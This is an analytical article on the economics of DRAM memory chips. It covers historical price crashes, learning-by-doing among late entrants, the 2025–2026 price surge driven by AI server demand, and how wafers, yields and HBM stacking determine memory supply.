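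Prices dropped when PC demand weakened after the rush that followed the release of Windows 95, just as output from many new fabs was reaching the market. By October 1996 memory prices had fallen 80%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Memory-Chip Prices Rebound a Little Bit After 80 Percent Drop*. Lawrence, a technology journalist, reported analysts' estimates that plants built in the previous three years had created 15–20% too much capacity worldwide. At one point the spot price of a 16-megabit chip fell below $6, less than the $7–8 it cost to make.

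An 80% fall is far more than the earlier illustrative elasticities imply. With those numbers, 20% more supply lowers the price by 37%. A normal year's decline of a further 30% brings the total fall to about 56%. Buyers were probably also using up stocks, or demand responded even less to price than the example assumes.

The losses led Fujitsu to leave DRAM in 1999, and Hitachi and NEC to combine their DRAM businesses into a new company, Elpida. Toshiba left in 2001. According to the museum, Korean makers had overtaken Japanese ones in 1998.

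The new leaders did not always compete. According to the US Department of Justice, Samsung and Hynix pleaded guilty to fixing prices at various times between April 1999 and June 2002, and the victims included Dell, IBM and Apple. Both were Korean makers that had entered the market less than twenty years before the price-fixing. Samsung paid a fine of $300 million, Hynix $185 million, Germany's Infineon $160 million and Elpida $84 million. Several executives also went to prison.

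### How newcomers caught up

When a fab starts making a new chip, as much as 90% of its output may be faulty, but with experience that share can fall below 10%. A late entrant therefore starts with higher costs than its established rivals, even if it has similar equipment.

Irwin and Klenow measured this effect with quarterly data on DRAM shipments and prices from 1974 to 1992, covering 32 companies and seven generations of chips, from 4K to 16 megabits. Companies keep their production costs secret, so the two economists inferred them from prices and market shares. Their model assumes that a maker with a larger share can charge more above its cost.

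They found that production costs fell by about 20% each time a maker's accumulated experience doubled. A company learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from a chip made by somebody else. Experience can therefore be written roughly as:

experience = own past output + 0.3 × all other makers' past output

Suppose the existing makers have produced 100 million chips of a new type, and one of them made 30 million. If each chip made by others counts as 0.3 of a maker's own, that maker's experience is 30 + 0.3 × 70, or 51. A newcomer that has made none has 0.3 × 100, or 30, so its costs are about 19% higher. If the newcomer then makes 10 million chips while the others make no more, the gap shrinks to about 10%. The output figures are invented, but they illustrate why an entrant may accept losses at first, because making its early chips reduces the cost of its later ones.

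Knowledge spread between countries as easily as within them. Japanese companies learned no faster than others, and the data did not show that they learned more from each other than from foreign rivals. The study could not determine how knowledge spread, but engineers may have taken it with them when they changed jobs, or companies may have shared it in joint ventures. An entrant without access to those channels could learn more slowly than the averages suggest.

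Little experience carried over from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful carryover in only two of the seven generations they tested, so an established maker lost much of its lead whenever the industry moved to a new chip. Seven companies entered the market with the 64K generation, while five left. A late entrant had the best chance when a new generation began, if it could make the new chip.

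Later research supports the general picture but lowers some of the estimates. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* accounts for the several products each company makes and finds smaller learning effects in DRAM, which are largest early in a product's life. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the gains to deliberate work on yields, not just to running more wafers. It also finds that companies lose some of what they have learned when they move a process to another site, so even an experienced maker has to relearn part of it in a new fab.

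Irwin and Klenow also assumed a demand elasticity of 1.8, which was in the middle of the estimates then available and is six times the figure used in the earlier examples. Their figure applies to a single generation of chips, which buyers could often replace with another, and to a period when cheaper memory quickly created new uses for computers. If demand responded that strongly, 4% more supply would lower the price by only about 2%.

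### Taiwan, Qimonda and the glut of 2007–2009

The third expansion began during a shortage in 2006. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Lee, 2015) describes a race among DRAM makers to add capacity, which turned the shortage into an extreme glut. Taiwanese companies such as Nanya and Powerchip took part, as did Qimonda, which Infineon had spun off that year. Samsung and the other leaders were expanding too. Qimonda was hardly a newcomer, since its business came from Siemens, which had made DRAM in the 1980s. This episode is therefore better evidence about rapid expansion by smaller makers than about the entry of new ones.

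Prices began to collapse well before the worst of the financial crisis. In the second quarter of 2007, the average price per megabit fell by 39% while DRAM revenue fell by 24%, according to figures from the research firm iSuppli in Fortune (2007). This implies that shipments rose by about 25%. Over the whole of 2007, the price per bit fell by 51%. It fell by another 53% in 2008, as Evertiq reports from iSuppli's data, compared with a usual decline of about 30% a year. By the end of 2008, DRAM cost less than half of what it would have cost after two years of usual declines.

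Extra capacity seems to have caused most of the first year's price fall, and the financial crisis deepened the second year's. Chip History Center's *The DRAM crash of 2008* notes that DRAM prices had not fallen by at least 50% two years in a row since the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. In both periods, a glut of chips coincided with a severe economic shock.

By the fourth quarter of 2008, DRAM prices were below the cost of makers' materials, according to TrendForce's *DDR2 1Gb price may surge up to 1.2* (2009). Makers cut production from a peak of 1.25 million wafers a month to 920,000. Qimonda, which had older technology and smaller fabs than its main competitors, declared bankruptcy on January 23, 2009. Some of its technology later passed to CXMT.

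Qimonda's own fabs could process 60,000 to 70,000 wafers a month, or up to 90,000 including those Winbond processed for it. DRAMeXchange's *Qimonda bankruptcy effect, DDR2 1Gb spot price intraday up 25%* (2009) reports that the spot price of a common chip rose 25% in one day when trading resumed after the Lunar New Year. But the industry had already cut output by 330,000 wafers a month, several times Qimonda's capacity, so those cuts probably did more than the bankruptcy to end the glut.

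### Busts with only three large makers

Elpida went bankrupt in 2012 after five consecutive quarters of losses, according to Im's *How Did Samsung Become the DRAM Champion?*, and Micron bought it the following year. The average price of a DRAM chip rose by 48% in 2013 and 26% in 2014, according to SemiWiki. By the third quarter of 2015, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together had 94% of the market, according to figures AnandTech reported. The market still had a glut with only three large makers, and prices fell steeply from the second half of 2015 as makers competed for market share and stocks built up.

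Two larger busts followed. From autumn 2018 to the end of 2019, contract prices for common PC memory fell by more than half. Cloud companies had bought heavily during the preceding boom and then paused to use up their stocks, while new capacity was still arriving. CXMT began production in 2019, too late and on too small a scale to have caused the fall.

The bust of 2022–2023 followed the end of the pandemic boom in PCs and other electronics. Kim (2023), in *World sees historic collapse in memory chip prices*, reported two of the worst quarterly drops on record at the end of 2022. In the first quarter of 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, but conditions were back to normal by 2024. CXMT was larger by then, but still a minor supplier.

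Established makers can therefore cause a severe glut on their own if they expand during a boom and demand then weakens, so it is hard to blame the crashes of 1985 and 1996 entirely on Japanese or Korean entry. Entrants added to the excess capacity, but prices would probably have fallen steeply in a downturn anyway.

### How long entry took to affect prices, and by how much

New makers took years to visibly affect prices. Japanese firms made their first large gains in 1978 and 1979, and prices fell steeply in the recessions of 1981 and 1985. Korean firms began their push thirteen years before the crash of 1996. Both groups probably kept prices lower than they would otherwise have been long before these falls, but booming demand hid the effect. Both also became very large. Korea's share reached about 40% by 1996, more than four times CXMT's current 9%.

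The size of the effect is harder to establish. In 1985 and again in 2008, prices fell to roughly half the level that the usual decline would have produced. Weak demand and expansion by established makers also contributed to those gaps, so new or smaller makers presumably accounted for only part of them. Prices could also rise again once weaker companies had left, as they did for 256K chips in 1988.

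Large-scale entry has clearly happened only twice, plus a more doubtful case in the 2000s, and no statistical method can reliably separate the causes of price changes with so few cases. The two clear cases are also ones in which the new makers succeeded. Most of the 32 companies in Irwin and Klenow's data eventually stopped making DRAM, and U.S. Memories never built a fab. A new maker that fails early or never gets large may have no noticeable effect on prices.

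## How far have prices risen since 2025, and why?

Server DRAM is forecast to cost about six times as much at the end of 2026 as it did in the middle of 2025. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) reports that contract prices rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and forecasts a further rise of roughly 270% in 2026. At those rates, a module that cost $100 in the middle of 2025 cost $164 by the end of that year and would cost about $607 by the end of 2026.

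### Prices by quarter

DRAM prices rose modestly at first. Contract prices for most kinds of DRAM started rising again in the second quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%* (2025). TrendForce's *Transition between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends* (2025) forecast a 10–15% increase for conventional DRAM in the third quarter.

TrendForce then badly underestimated price rises in the next two quarters. It first expected prices to rise by 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised this to 18–23% in late October, and TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) raised it to 45–50% four weeks later. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) confirmed that last forecast. For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook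 for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) replaced a forecast of 55–60% with one of 90–95%. The actual increase was 93–98%, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) reports that first-quarter prices also exceeded the "AI Stretch Case", the scenario that other analysts had treated as the upper limit.

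Forecasts have been more accurate since then. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) predicted a rise of 58–63% for the second quarter. That was probably close, since revenue rose 59.5% while shipments grew only modestly, though TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* gives no exact figure for prices. For the third quarter, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of 13–18%. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce's estimate at the end of the quarter was the same.

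| Quarter | Forecast change in conventional DRAM contract prices | Actual change | DRAM revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | – | rising, no figure | 31.6 |
| Q3 2025 | +10–15% | rising, no figure | 41.4 |
| Q4 2025 | +8–13%, later +45–50% | +45–50% | 53.6 |
| Q1 2026 | +55–60%, later +90–95% | +93–98% | 97.0 |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | rising, no figure | 154.7 |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | +13–18% (estimate) | 192.6 |
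| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | not yet known | not yet known |

Multiplying the six increases together, using forecasts where actual figures are not available, gives a conventional DRAM price 6.0 to 7.6 times that of the second quarter of 2025. The multiple for server DRAM is near the bottom of that range.

Prices for individual chips have risen about as much. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or from 54 cents to $3 per gigabit. An older 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs reached $27.50 in October 2026, or $3.44 per gigabit, which is more than the newer DDR5 chip.

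### Revenue and shipments

DRAM makers' revenue rose about 365% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, from $41.4 billion to $192.6 billion. Counterpoint's figures show almost the same increase, 369%. TrendForce's latest annual forecasts, reported in IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026), imply revenue of about $680 billion for 2026. Revenue for the first three quarters was $444 billion, which leaves nearly $240 billion for the fourth.

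Shipments have grown far less than revenue. Counterpoint says that shipments measured in bits rose by about 4%, which 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) reports as growth over the previous quarter. TechRadar sets this widely repeated figure beside the 369% rise in revenue as if both covered a year, which makes the contrast look starker than it is.

Shipments probably grew somewhat more over the full year, with reports suggesting a total of perhaps 5–10%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Samsung's and SK hynix's shipments rose by a low single-digit percentage, while Micron's fell by about 4%. TrendForce expected little or no growth in the following quarter. After that came a modest rise, and then Counterpoint's 4%. If shipments did grow by 5–10%, the average price of a gigabit rose a little more than fourfold, from about 45 cents to Counterpoint's $1.90. For comparison, server memory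 cost about $1 per gigabit at the peak of the 2018 boom.

Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose more, by a factor of about 5.3 over the same four quarters. Part of the difference is due to HBM, since makers had agreed on most of its 2026 prices before the shortage. Contract timing also matters. Micron's average price rose only 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with about 40% for Samsung, because Micron had negotiated its contracts earlier.

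Conventional DRAM accounts for most of the new revenue. According to Counterpoint figures reported by 凤凰网, DDR revenue rose by 500% and LPDDR revenue by nearly 400% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. HBM revenue grew more slowly, almost doubling, so its share of the market fell during the AI boom.

### Too few fabs, and more wafers for HBM

DRAM makers entered the boom with little room to expand production. To open a fab in 2026, a maker would have had to start building it around 2023, during the last bust, when there was little reason to.

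The evidence for a lack of factory space is strong. TrendForce's *Server DRAM Price Surge* (November 2025) noted that new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls in which makers process wafers, would take several years to reach large-scale production. The three large makers have since added wafers only in small amounts, by running existing lines more efficiently, buying other companies' cleanrooms and taking space from other products. Some converted flash lines to DRAM, even though flash was also in short supply. It is less certain that the slump caused the lack of space. Makers planning in a good year might also have built too little, because hardly anyone expected AI companies to need so many ordinary servers.

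HBM reduced how much memory existing fabs could produce, because it needs many more wafers per bit. By TrendForce's estimates for the end of 2025, the three large makers' total output would have been about 12% higher if they had made only conventional DRAM. The further shift to HBM during 2026 lowers output per wafer by about another 4%.

This is a large effect in a market where small gaps between supply and demand move prices sharply, and TechInsights considers it one reason the current boom differs from earlier ones. HBM had already tightened the market, but something else must have triggered the price surge in late 2025, since TrendForce found that some makers were already moving capacity back to DDR5 by November.

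The first price rises came from a narrower shortage. During 2025 the three large makers announced that they would stop making DDR4 and its phone equivalent, LPDDR4X, to free capacity for newer products. Customers who still needed the old chips rushed to stock up. Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* traces the start of the price increase to this episode and describes its later spread to all conventional DRAM. Consistent with this, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) found that server DDR5 prices had risen only modestly by August 2025, while DDR4 prices had risen more. The operating margin of Taiwan's Nanya, which still makes DDR4 and DDR3, rose from 6% to 39% in one quarter. Its quarterly revenue has since grown from $627 million to almost $4.2 billion.

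### Cloud orders and AI agents

Orders from cloud companies turned a shortage of older chips into a general one. Until the autumn of 2025, these companies had concentrated on servers with AI accelerators. As more people began using AI models, the companies also ordered large numbers of general-purpose servers, which need RDIMMs of every size. TrendForce's *Server DIMM Price Oct. 2025* (2025) found that by October they were putting up little resistance to higher prices and were already negotiating for 2027. By November, DRAM makers had almost no stock left to meet the extra orders.

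The best evidence that demand surprised the industry is the increase in TrendForce's forecast for server shipments. In October 2025, the firm expected worldwide shipments to grow by about 4% in 2026. By July 2026, it had raised that figure to 17%, in *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026). No memory maker could have built a new fab in the nine months between the two forecasts.

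Spending is a less reliable guide. TrendForce expects the large cloud companies' capital expenditure to rise by 98% in 2026, but estimates that DRAM and flash will make up 47% of that year's total. The rest, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would therefore cost only about 5% more than the companies' entire capital expenditure in 2025. Much of the increase is a result of higher memory prices, so it cannot also be counted as a cause of them.

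Cloud companies' willingness to pay affected every other buyer. PC and phone makers had to match what cloud companies paid or lose their allocation. Cloud companies were still driving the market a year later. According to Evertiq, contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because North American cloud companies ordered additional RDIMMs after signing their long-term agreements.

AI agents have added to this demand by increasing the number of CPUs used per GPU. Counterpoint estimates that cloud AI systems have gone from four GPUs per CPU to two, and are heading toward one. It also notes that each CPU in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks can have nearly three times as much DRAM as in the previous generation. With two GPUs per CPU instead of four, a system with 72 GPUs would have 36 CPUs instead of 18. At 1.5 terabytes per CPU, it would need 54 terabytes of conventional DRAM instead of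 27, while the amount of HBM would stay the same.

A shortage of server CPUs in the first half of 2026 and the rapid growth of DDR revenue both fit this explanation. However, agents probably do more to explain why the boom continued than why it began. TrendForce attributed the orders of late 2025 and early 2026 to inference (running trained models) and emphasized agents only when explaining the second quarter. Analysts also disagree about the current ratio of GPUs to CPUs, so nobody can say precisely how much agents have added to memory demand.

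### Buying ahead of the shortage

US cloud companies kept buying DRAM in the second quarter of 2026 because supply looked likely to be tight in 2027, even though a shortage of CPUs had already left them with more DRAM than they could use. Makers had begun telling customers how much to expect in 2027, and TrendForce estimated from this that RDIMM supply would grow by only 15–20%, much more slowly than server CPU shipments. PC makers have also been buying aggressively ahead of 2027.

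The reports show that companies are stockpiling, but not how much. Even a small amount would matter, because server memory makes up so much of demand. TrendForce estimates that HBM and RDIMMs together take 51% of the world's DRAM bits in 2026. HBM accounts for about 9 points of that, which leaves about 42% for RDIMMs. If server companies added two weeks' worth of RDIMMs to their stocks over the year, they would raise world demand by about 1.6%, which is as large as the entire shortage TrendForce sees in 2026.

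### How large is the shortage?

TrendForce estimates that DRAM supply will fall short of demand by 1–2% in 2026 and by more in 2027. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the shortage at a high single-digit percentage, rising to the low or mid teens. At the third quarter's rate of shipments, even 1.5% of a year's supply would fill about 10,000 Vera Rubin racks.

The size of a shortage depends on the price at which one measures demand. High prices have already led many buyers to give up or make do with less, and an estimate of what is missing at today's prices leaves those buyers out. An estimate of what customers would have bought at the old prices includes them. The two can differ enormously when prices have risen fourfold:

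shortage at the old price ≈ 4 raised to the power of the demand elasticity − 1

With a demand elasticity of 0.05, the shortage at the old price is about 7% of supply, and with 0.1 it is about 15%. With the 0.3 used in earlier examples, it would be 52%. That seems too high, which suggests that demand for DRAM responds very little to price in the short run. The shortage could therefore be 1–2% at current prices and in the teens at the prices customers had originally planned for.

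High prices can remove a lot of demand for memory in phones and PCs. About half of all DRAM bits go to uses other than HBM and RDIMMs. If the buyers of that half took a fifth less memory, they would free up almost 10% of the world's supply. That is an upper limit, since this half also includes LPDDR for AI servers, but it is several times TrendForce's estimate of the gap.

Estimates can also differ in what they count as demand. Customers who fear a shortage may place the same order with two makers or order extra to stockpile, so an analyst who adds up unfilled orders will get a higher figure than one who works from the number of servers and phones built. Estimates also depend on the product, because a shortage of server DRAM can be much worse than the average for all DRAM.

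*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. The makers' total output is unlikely to be falling that much, because TrendForce expects bit shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. The sources probably mean the memory left for module makers and other buyers without large contracts.

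There is wider agreement that 2027 will be tighter. TrendForce expects server shipments to grow by more than 17% in 2027. RDIMM supply growth of 15–20% would roughly match that if each server used the same amount of memory, but newer systems are designed to hold more. Goldman Sachs thinks 2027 could be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Buyers can still narrow the gap by putting less memory in each server.

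### Slower increases in late 2026

Price increases have slowed since the summer, from 58–63% in the second quarter to a forecast 10–15% in the fourth. But conventional DRAM already cost about six times its mid-2025 price in the third quarter, so a further 10–15% would add 60–90% of the mid-2025 price.

TrendForce gives two reasons for the slowdown, Evertiq reports. Price ceilings in long-term agreements now cover nearly half of the volume customers buy, and PC and phone makers are close to the limit of what they can pay. A slowdown caused by price ceilings is weak evidence that the shortage is easing, because ceilings hold down prices without adding any memory.

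The largest buyers are also showing early signs of caution. IT之家 reports that some cloud companies cut their orders for server memory from the fourth quarter, although others quickly took up the supply. According to 第一财经, DRAM purchasing has slowed slightly as companies reconsider their plans for 2027 and 2028. They worry that changes in US policy could delay data centres, and that NVIDIA may change how it helps finance smaller cloud companies. TrendForce expects quarterly price increases to keep shrinking in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

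Consumer electronics have suffered most. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%, according to TechRadar. Samsung's phone and network division made an operating loss in a quarter when the company as a whole earned a record profit of about $80 billion. Phone makers have raised prices and cut production plans, and higher memory costs are hurting notebook sales.

Weak sales of phones and PCs would normally push DRAM prices down, but DRAM makers are moving capacity to server memory, so supply to consumer electronics companies is shrinking along with their demand. DRAM for televisions and set-top boxes has become more expensive even though those devices are selling poorly, because the large DRAM makers have cut production of it. PC makers are still buying as much as they can because the supply of PC memory could fall in 2027, according to TrendForce.

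## How do wafers and yields turn into memory supply?

Memory makers describe their expansion plans in wafers per month, but buyers need gigabytes, and a maker's share of the world's wafers can be well above its share of the memory. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that CXMT, for example, had 11–13% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity in 2025 but shipped only 9% of the bits. By those figures, a CXMT wafer delivered between a fifth and a third fewer bits than the average wafer elsewhere, even though other makers used many of their wafers for HBM, which yields fewer bits per wafer.

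### From wafers to gigabytes

A fab's monthly output is the product of four numbers:

bits per month = wafers per month × chips per wafer × yield × bits per chip

The number of chips per wafer depends mostly on the size of the chip. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm², but rectangular chips leave gaps along its round edge. If A is the area of one chip in mm², a standard approximation is:

chips per wafer ≈ 70,686 ÷ A − 942 ÷ √(2A)

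The first term is the wafer's area divided by the chip's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips at the edge.

Chip size depends on the process node. Recent DRAM nodes are called 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest, though Micron calls its version of 1c "1-gamma". *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics*, from TechInsights, lists a 16-gigabit chip on the 1a node at 52.61 mm², so about 1,250 fit on a wafer. Wang and colleagues put the normal yield of a mature node at 85–90%. At 90%, each wafer provides 1,125 working chips of 2 gigabytes each, so 100,000 wafers provide 225 million gigabytes. That is enough for about 3.5 million 64-gigabyte server modules, not counting chips for error correction.

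The same calculation gives very different results for other chips and yields. Choe's *Industry-leading DDR5 Technology* lists an area of 75.21 mm² for SK hynix's first 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, made on the older 1y node. The bit density in TechInsights' *Samsung K4K6E165YE D1b 16Gb LPDDR5X Process Analysis* implies an area of about 36 mm² for a 16-gigabit phone chip on the 1b node.

| 16-gigabit chip | Area (mm²) | Chips per wafer | Yield | Memory from 100,000 wafers (million GB) |
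|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung LPDDR5X, 1b | 36 | 1,850 | 90% | 333 |
| SK hynix DDR5, 1a | 52.6 | 1,250 | 90% | 225 |
| SK hynix DDR5, 1a | 52.6 | 1,250 | 85% | 213 |
| SK hynix DDR5, 1a | 52.6 | 1,250 | 60% | 150 |
| SK hynix DDR5, 1y | 75.2 | 860 | 90% | 155 |
| SK hynix DDR5, 1y | 75.2 | 860 | 60% | 103 |

The 60% yield is illustrative. An old node at a mature yield gives about as much memory as a newer node at 60%, and a fab with both disadvantages produces less than half as much as one with neither. CXMT's 16-gigabit DDR5 chip measures 66.99 mm², according to SemiWiki. A wafer therefore holds about 970 of them, 22% fewer than it would hold of SK hynix's 1a chip, not counting any difference in yield.

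Yield also affects cost. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* divides the cost of a wafer by the memory it provides:

cost per gigabyte = wafer cost ÷ (chips per wafer × yield × gigabytes per chip)

A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so a maker with a 60% yield pays 50% more per gigabyte than one with a 90% yield. For a maker processing 100,000 wafers of the 1a chip a month, one percentage point of yield is worth about $38 million a month at the average price of about $15 per gigabyte in the third quarter of 2026. Yield also depends partly on the test standard. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025) proposes moving more error correction from the memory chips to the memory controller, so that makers could sell chips they now reject.

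### How makers raise the yield of a new node

A speck of dust, a misaligned layer or a badly formed capacitor can ruin a chip. Makers build spare rows and columns of cells into each chip to repair small faults, but they discard chips with larger ones. To raise the yield, engineers test every chip on a finished wafer, map the failures and trace them to one of the hundreds of production steps. They then adjust that step and run more wafers. Each round is slow because a wafer spends months in the fab.

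Makers rarely publish their yields, but press reports give a rough history of Samsung's 1c node. TweakTown's *Samsung's 1c DRAM yields leap* describes a rise from about zero to 40% during 2025. An insider told the newspaper Chosun that Samsung was aiming for 60% in cold tests and 70–80% in hot tests by the end of the year. Makers test at both temperatures because heat makes cells lose their charge faster and cold makes them harder to write. TweakTown's *Samsung's next-gen 1c DRAM test yields for its HBM4 rumored at 65%* reports a rumored intermediate yield of 65%, and Tsai and Chen's *Samsung's HBM4 business shows promise as 1c DRAM yield nears 80%* reports a yield of nearly 80% in October 2025. By early 2026 the yield had passed 80%.

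When yield rises from 40% to 80%, the same wafers provide twice as much memory. A fab can therefore reach its planned number of wafers well before its planned output. To avoid starting too early, Samsung internally reviews a node's yield, performance and productivity before approving it for mass production (Financial News, 2026). Some nodes also reach mature yields faster than others. Micron told investors in March 2026 that 1-gamma had done so faster than any of its earlier nodes (MarketBeat, 2026).

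### Why losses multiply in an HBM stack

HBM production has two yields. The front-end yield is the share of chips on the wafer that work, and the stacking yield is the share of finished stacks that work. They multiply because a chip has to work and then end up in a working stack. If both are 80%, 64% of the chips the fab started reach a customer. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's 8-high HBM3 at 35% for the front end and 70% for stacking, or about 25% overall.

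Samsung's HBM4 yield rose from below 60% in February 2026 to 80% in August, according to Korean press reports cited in TrendForce's *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026). SK hynix's was also in the 80% range. These figures may cover only stacking and exclude chips lost on the wafer, in which case Samsung's overall yield would be closer to 65%.

The stacking yield itself depends on the number of layers. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, explain the basic relationship:

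stacking yield ≈ (success rate of one bond) raised to the power of the number of bonds

An 8-high stack has eight DRAM chips on top of a logic chip, so it needs eight bonds, and a 12-high stack needs twelve. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, the formula gives a yield of 92% for the 8-high stack and 89% for the 12-high stack, slightly above the 87% that Patel and colleagues report for 12 layers. The gap between the 8-high and 12-high yields grows quickly when bonding is less reliable.

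| Success rate per bond | 8-high | 12-high | 16-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

Each failed 12-high stack also wastes more good chips than a failed 8-high stack. If each bond has a 99% chance of succeeding, about 8 in every 100 stacks fail when they are 8-high, wasting about 62 chips. When they are 12-high, about 11 fail, wasting about 136 chips.

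Real 12-high stacks have lower yields than the formula gives because the success rate per bond falls as stacks get taller. A slight tilt that is harmless in one layer can add up to a serious misalignment over twelve. Makers also have to grind each chip thinner to keep a taller stack within the height limit, and thinner chips warp and crack more easily. Wang and colleagues write that these losses are one reason NVIDIA's next accelerator, Rubin Ultra, is likely to use 12-high stacks instead of 16-high.

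A stack that passes testing can still cause losses later, because one undetected bad DRAM chip can threaten the entire package, including the much more expensive GPUs. Memory makes up about 90% of the silicon in a typical package with two GPUs and eight 12-high stacks, according to Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni, whose talk Fireside Alpha summarises.

### Why HBM needs about three times as many wafers

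Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that HBM3E consumes three times the wafer supply of DDR5 on the same process, DIGITIMES reports. Another Micron executive, Sumit Sadana, expects the ratio to approach four to one with HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, according to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026). TrendForce's own estimates of how makers divide their wafers and bits imply a lower ratio, between 2.5 and 2.9.

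Part of the difference comes from the chip's design. Power and data reach the upper layers of a stack through vertical connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs), which take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells. Patel and colleagues find that an SK hynix DDR4 chip holds 0.296 gigabits per mm² and an HBM3 chip only 0.16, so the DDR4 chip fits 85% more memory into the same area. In the newer HBM3E, SK hynix increased the number of TSVs almost sixfold to deliver power more evenly, because refreshing many layers of DRAM takes a lot of power.

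HBM chips are also more likely to contain a defect because they are larger. A typical HBM3 chip measures 121 mm², according to *PAM* (2026), more than twice the area of SK hynix's 1a DDR5 chip. If defects fall randomly across the wafer, a simple model of yield is:

yield ≈ e raised to the power of −(defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

At an illustrative 0.25 defects per cm², the DDR5 chip would have a yield of 88% and the HBM3 chip 74%. In practice, spare cells raise both yields, but stricter requirements lower the yield of HBM chips.

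Stacking losses account for most of the rest. With a stacking yield of 80%, the three effects combine to give:

1.85 × (88 ÷ 74) × (1 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 2.75

With a stacking yield of 70%, the result is 3.1. This ratio is approximate because the calculation combines chips of different generations, but it shows that known differences in design and yield are large enough to explain Micron's figure. Better yields should lower the ratio over time, while taller stacks and additional TSVs raise it. Micron expects a net increase. Its head of operations, Manish Bhatia, said that the ratio rises with each generation (S&P Global, 2026).

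### What happens when wafers move to HBM

Suppose a maker produces only conventional DRAM and then moves 10% of its wafers to HBM. If an HBM wafer produces a third as much memory as a conventional one, the maker's total output falls by 6.7%, from 100 units to 93.3 (90 + 10 ÷ 3). If it produces a quarter as much, output falls by 7.5%.

The percentage loss is larger for a maker that already produces HBM, because it starts with a smaller total output of bits. TrendForce estimates that the three large makers will use about 22% of their wafers for HBM at the end of 2026. If they moved another 10% of all their wafers to HBM, at three to one, their total output of bits would fall by about 8%. HBM output would rise by 45%, but companies that buy only conventional DRAM would see its supply fall by 13%.

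TrendForce reports that SK hynix used around 30% of its DRAM capacity for HBM in 2025, and that the Korean news outlet The Bell projected nearly 40% by 2027. If HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, that shift would cut SK hynix's bit output by 8%. The company would then need 9% more wafers, or an equal gain in bits per wafer, to make up the difference.

### More memory from existing fabs

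A maker can also increase supply by upgrading a fab to a newer node, which produces more bits per wafer. Micron's *1γ (1-gamma) DDR5 DRAM* gives the gain from 1-beta to 1-gamma as more than 30% for a 16-gigabit chip. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) report in *Memory Mania* that Samsung's 1c node provides about 70% more bits per wafer than its 1a node at the same yield. The two figures are consistent, since 1c is two generations after 1a and two successive 30% gains compound to 69%.

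Upgrading to a new node increases memory supply only if the new node's yield is high enough. If the old node has a yield of 87.5%, a new node with 30% more chips per wafer needs a yield of 67% to match its output per wafer. A Samsung 1c wafer would deliver 22% less memory than a mature 1a wafer at a yield of 40%, and 55% more at a yield of 80%.

Upgrading also interrupts production. Workers have to remove old tools, install and calibrate new ones, and run test wafers that the maker cannot sell. Suppose a fab that processes 100,000 wafers a month closes a fifth of its lines for three months, losing 60,000 wafers. If the converted lines then produce 30% more bits per wafer, they gain the equivalent of 6,000 old wafers a month and need ten months to make up the loss. Low initial yields would lengthen the recovery, so a maker that upgrades during a shortage may make the shortage slightly worse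 at first.

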